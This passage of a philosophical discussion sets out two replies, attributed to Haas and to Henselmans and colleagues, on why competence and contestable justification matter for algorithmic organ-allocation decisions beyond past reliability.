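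Haas and colleagues reply that nobody can observe reliability in every situation, so people have to infer it from a limited record. They think competence would be the best evidence for it. An organ-allocation system that relied on waiting time might match expert decisions for years because waiting time happened to correlate with medical need. If a new treatment then kept some patients stable for much longer, waiting time would stop indicating need. A system that responded to need itself would adjust, but this one would start making bad decisions, even though its past record had shown no sign of a problem.

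This reply values competence as evidence of reliability, so it would no longer apply if reliability were somehow guaranteed. A different reply would still apply in that case. Henselmans and colleagues start from the idea that people who make contested moral decisions owe those affected a justification that they can challenge. A patient whom the system passes over can reasonably ask why. If the explanation is only a well-written text that played no part in the decision, the patient has nothing real to contest, even when the decision was right.
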